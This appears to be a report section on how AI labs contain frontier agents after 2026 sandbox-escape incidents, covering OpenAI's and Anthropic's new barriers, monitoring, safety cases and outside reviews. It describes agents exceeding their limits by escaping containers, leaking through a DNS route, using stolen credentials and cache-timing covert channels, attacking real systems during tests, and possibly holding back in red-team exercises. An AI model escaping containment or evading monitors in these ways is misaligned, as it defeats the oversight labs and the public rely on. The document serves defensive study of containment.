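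Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest in May 2026, tested complete products. Competitors had to attack Claude Code, Codex or Cursor through normal use, for example by having the agent open a malicious web page or file. Tricking the model didn't count unless the attack also crossed a security boundary. Competitors demonstrated vulnerabilities in all three products, though the companies already knew about some of the flaws. The contest shows that all of a product's protections can fail together, but not how often this happens or which protections stopped the failed attempts.

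## What must a laboratory do to contain its most capable systems?

A laboratory has to assume that its most capable agents will get past any single barrier. So it needs several barriers that don't share a weakness, and a way to detect and stop an agent that has got past some of them. OpenAI and Anthropic both rebuilt their test environments this way after July 2026, but most of the evidence that the new environments work comes from the companies themselves.

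### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI listed its changes in its technical report on the July attack. The table pairs the main ones with the problems they address.

| Measure | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Run untrusted code in virtual machines | On 19 July, agents used a recently published kernel flaw to leave a software container and take over the machine beneath it |
| Give high-risk work no internet access, direct or indirect | The agents had no direct connection, but they could reach a service that did |
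| Put separate network barriers around the sandbox and the whole cluster of machines | One failure could open the way out, and agents with stolen cloud credentials created new public entry points to internal systems |
| Harden, isolate or replace shared services | The package service offered a way around the other barriers |
| Attack the environment regularly with AI agents | Systems keep changing, and several harmless-looking changes can together open a gap |
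| Build tools that stop a whole class of tests at once | On 19 July, more than five hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the tests |

The rule against indirect access is the hardest to follow. Engineers can disconnect a machine with one setting, but they also have to check every service that machine can reach, and every service those services can reach. OpenAI removed the package service from this environment. It also extended its isolation rules to software that only processes a model's output, because a malicious output could compromise that software (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). The strictest rules cover all cyber tests and all work with Astra, the model that OpenAI later rated Critical.

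Monitoring the models' reasoning and actions adds a further layer of protection, and uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. When the monitoring raises an alert about a critical boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. On 27 June, by contrast, the responders let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule makes stopping the default, which may help more than a better detector would. OpenAI's *Safety* page also lists Control Room, a tool announced on 9 November for tracking and stopping AI workloads.

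### Three barriers and 1,200 runs

OpenAI stresses that its barriers should be independent, and some arithmetic with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. Suppose an agent gets past each of three barriers in one run out of 100. If the failures are independent, it gets past all three in one run out of a million. Now suppose there is also a shared flaw, such as a stolen administrator account that controls all three barriers, and that an agent finds it in one run out of 1,000. If *p* is the chance of passing one barrier and *s* the chance of finding the shared flaw, the chance of escape is

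*P* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*p*<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.001

The shared flaw makes escape about a thousand times as likely. A fourth barrier that the same account controls would hardly help, since *P* would still be about one in 1,000. The laboratory would do better to spend the money on finding the shared flaw.

One in 1,000 may sound acceptable, but laboratories run their tests many times. Over 1,200 independent runs, which is about the number of agents that used the main message board in July, the chance of at least one escape is

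1 − 0.999<sup>1,200</sup> ≈ 70%

If each run has a one-in-a-million chance of an escape, the chance of at least one escape in 1,000 runs is about 0.1%. But OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in one month. To keep the chance of any escape below 1% over 20,000 runs, the chance per run has to be below about one in two million. Testing alone can hardly establish that. If no agent escapes in *n* test runs, the escape rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so the laboratory would need about six million runs without an escape.

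Real runs are not independent. If the sandbox has no flaw that a given model can find, a thousand more runs won't produce an escape, so the 70% figure may be too high. But agents that share discoveries can turn one success into hundreds, as they did in July. The calculation also treats every escape as equally bad, but an agent that escapes for a minute and triggers an alarm may do no harm.

### The September leak

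OpenAI also built what it calls an offline world, a large store of saved web pages in which models can learn to browse and search without accessing real websites, but its isolation was incomplete. On 20 September, an agent in training had to identify the author of a blog post and got no useful results from its search tool. It discovered that the environment's DNS service, which looks up the network addresses of websites, was forwarding queries outside the environment, and it used these queries to question a public chatbot.

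Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that the monitoring system detected this in under 15 minutes and a person soon began reviewing it. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued until someone cancelled it about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then blocked the route at two independent layers and paused frontier training.

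During the pause, OpenAI had its most cyber-capable models attack its defences to find weaknesses (red-teaming). Teams of agents worked on isolated copies of the infrastructure, with access to code and configuration details that an ordinary test agent would not have. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the agents escaped from hardened virtual machines and found new paths to the internet. Agents on separate tasks also found a covert channel of the kind Lampson worried about in 1973. They could communicate by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load.

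Even an offline environment needs some connections, and OpenAI had kept a few to services for metrics, logging and authentication. The agents found flaws in almost all of these services that gave limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI said it had patched the software, tightened the network restrictions and told the suppliers.

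In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI concluded overall that any route to the internet the agents found was either hard to use or visible to its monitors. This is a weaker claim than saying no route exists. It means OpenAI is relying on its monitors, and on someone acting on their alerts faster than in September.

The exercise also helped people outside OpenAI. The agents found that attackers could exploit a bug in Brotli, a compression tool that much web software uses. Brotli's developers had fixed the bug in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but had not released a new version. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they have since released one.

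OpenAI plans to train its frontier models without live internet access until better safeguards justify restoring it. The company didn't describe those improvements, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

### Should test sites be physically disconnected?

Some specialists want laboratories to go further. Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos said in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox* in July that such tests should be run "completely air-gapped away from the internet". An air-gapped system has no cable or wireless link to the outside. An air gap would have closed the routes that OpenAI's agents used in July and September, since each ran through a service with an outside connection.

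Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that disconnecting the data centres would add enough security to justify the cost. In comments quoted in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, he said it would mean stationing research teams at sites around the world.

Pilling was talking about tests and Adler about whole data centres, so both could be right. Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips, and engineers have to watch and adjust it constantly. A hacking test needs only a model, some tools and a set of target programs, so it could run at a much smaller, disconnected site. The laboratory would have to carry a copy of the model there and guard it, and researchers would have to travel to the site or wait for results. The extra work and delay seem reasonable for the few tests in which a laboratory switches off a very capable model's safeguards and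 asks it to hack.

### Anthropic's rules for testers

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests run by an outside company. A configuration mistake had left the test environment connected to the internet, so the models didn't have to break out. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration itself.

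The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and nobody noticed it for about three months. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress noted in a follow-up letter to Anthropic that the company began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. The office found nothing to suggest that Anthropic's own systems would have caught the incidents.

Anthropic has since built a classifier to detect attempts to probe or escape a test environment. It blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also moved its high-risk cyber tests to more strongly isolated environments and has its unreleased models try to break out of them.

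Organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards now have to follow new rules:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and the testers verify this before every evaluation.
- The model first tries to escape under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.
- The testers confirm that each task is solvable.
- Every prompt lists the permitted targets and actions.
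- A monitor follows the run and ends it if the model leaves the permitted scope.

Under the rule on prompts, testers should write "You should not access the internet", which is an instruction, rather than "You do not have internet access", which is a claim that may be false. In the incidents disclosed in July, Claude had been told, falsely, that it had no internet access. According to the congressional letter, Mythos 5 correctly recognised that publishing a certain software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation.

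A laboratory needs both OpenAI's list, which is mostly about infrastructure, and Anthropic's, which is more about how people set up a test. Each company concentrated on what had gone wrong for it. Anthropic's rules would have caught some of OpenAI's problems, such as the probably impossible tasks in ExploitGym. Anthropic would need OpenAI's ban on indirect connections once one of its models, in a properly closed sandbox, looked for a service to exploit.

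Anthropic also tested whether a model is harder to contain when flawed training has rewarded it for getting around obstacles. It trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models went nearly as far. This supports OpenAI's explanation for what happened in July, though Anthropic doesn't claim that cheating in training is the only cause.

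### Slowing down the theft of a model

A laboratory must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its maker's safeguards, and an agent that copied its own weights out of the laboratory would make a much more lasting escape than one that sent out a few messages.

The weights are vulnerable because they are files, but their size helps the defender. Suppose they fill a terabyte and the network lets out only one megabyte a second. Copying them would then take more than 11 days. The intruder at Capita took nearly a terabyte in at most three days. A defender who checks the traffic once a day would have plenty of time to notice an 11-day transfer, but at a gigabyte a second the copying would take only 17 minutes.

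The limit has to apply to the whole site. If it applies to each machine separately, an attacker who controls 100 machines can send a hundredth of the file from each and finish in under three hours. A speed limit also does very little to stop an attack on somebody else's server, because such an attack needs little data.

OpenAI's new network controls include alarms for unusual volumes of outgoing data. Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights. OpenAI had earlier proposed keeping weights encrypted until they reach a graphics processor authorised to decrypt them, according to The Decoder. A thief who copied the stored file could not use it without the key.

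### Safety cases

Somebody has to decide whether these barriers are good enough together. Other industries do this with safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for AI developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

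On 28 September 2026, eight days after the DNS leak, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company wrote that laboratories should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse with the rigour applied to aircraft or nuclear plants.

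A safety case starts with a claim, such as that no agent in a training run can use the live internet for more than 30 minutes. The laboratory might argue that the sandbox blocks the connection, that the cluster's firewall blocks it if the sandbox fails, and that the run stops if both fail. Red-team attacks and configuration checks could provide evidence for the first two steps, and unannounced drills for the third. The September leak would have refuted this claim, since the agent had access for two and a half hours. A drill might have revealed beforehand that the automatic shutdown didn't work.

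The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning. Under these guidelines, saved versions of the model in training should attack the sandbox and every service the model could reach, to test containment. Records of agents' actions should go into storage that nobody can alter, and a serious alert should pause the run automatically. A safety case based on these guidelines would cover only reinforcement learning, so it wouldn't show that a model is safe to release.

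The weakest part is who judges the safety case. In British nuclear power, the operator writes the case and a government regulator assesses it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own safety leaders, makes recommendations to management, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says this review "may" happen. Board members can be more independent than managers, but they depend on the company for their information, and no outsider can reject the case.

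### What outsiders have checked

METR and Redwood Research examined how the agents behaved in July, and OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings about the attack. Neither review tested the rebuilt environment.

A pilot review from 21 July to 11 August was the closest thing to an outside test of the safeguards. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who could see OpenAI's internal code and documents and talk to some of its technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored.

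OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. They assessed the monitoring system as it stood by 21 July, before most of the changes. OpenAI received a 61-page report on their findings, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions.

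Two researchers found serious flaws in three weeks, which suggests that outside reviews are worth repeating. OpenAI's claims about its offline environment rest on tests by its own red team. That team had far more computing power than any outsider and reported embarrassing results, but OpenAI chose the team's goals and decided when the answers were good enough. In August, Anthropic was still planning an independent review, with METR, of its own incidents, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

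### Pauses in training and testing

Both companies paused some of their work while they made these changes. The table shows the status of each pause in December 2026, according to the latest reports.

| Company and work | Pause | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: changes to its training environments | About a month from April | Over; the company had to fix more than 10% of the environments |
| OpenAI: the research model behind most of the July attack | From 25 July | Shut down, with its weights in restricted storage |
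| OpenAI: reinforcement learning for models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Over by then, although the largest planned run was still on hold |
| Anthropic: outside cyber tests of unreleased models | August | Resumed under the new rules |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Several weeks in summer | Mostly resumed by 31 August, with some still paused |
| OpenAI: frontier training after the DNS leak | Late September | Resumed on 1 October without live internet, but not for the model involved |
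| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported in late September | Still held back on 18 November |

Most of these pauses lasted weeks, which is long enough to move tests to stronger sandboxes and fix known flaws, but hardly long enough for new research on why models behave this way. The companies also decided for themselves when to restart. OpenAI's safety-case guidelines could make such decisions easier to examine, if the company publishes the cases.

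### Time or false confidence?

The September leak is good evidence that containment, even if it eventually fails, slows an agent down and gives people a chance to respond. The barriers left the agent only a narrow channel, and it spent two and a half hours asking a chatbot questions. In July, agents with much better access did far more damage at Hugging Face in less than a day.

But a sandbox can also make people stop looking for escapes. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests in July because its staff thought they had repaired the hole. Anthropic's testers believed their environment was closed, and nobody discovered that it was open for about three months. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has added to those checks a deliberately broken hacking task with no permitted solution.

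Offline training has a subtler version of the same problem. Good behaviour among saved web pages doesn't establish how a model will behave on the live internet, which it may not have access to until employees or customers start using it. OpenAI accepts that it must then rely more on the model's own behaviour. Strict containment makes training safer but delays some of the evidence about how the model will act outside.

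Containment is worth having, provided the laboratory treats its confidence in a sandbox as temporary. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve its Zero Energy range, but two models solved it. A red-team result is good evidence only for models no more capable than the attacking models, and a laboratory's next model is usually more capable. OpenAI plans to have saved versions of the model being trained attack the sandbox, which addresses this problem as long as those versions try their hardest to get out. A model that recognises the exercise might hold back, so the guidelines also recommend tracking how often models realise they are being tested and setting a level above which the work has to stop.
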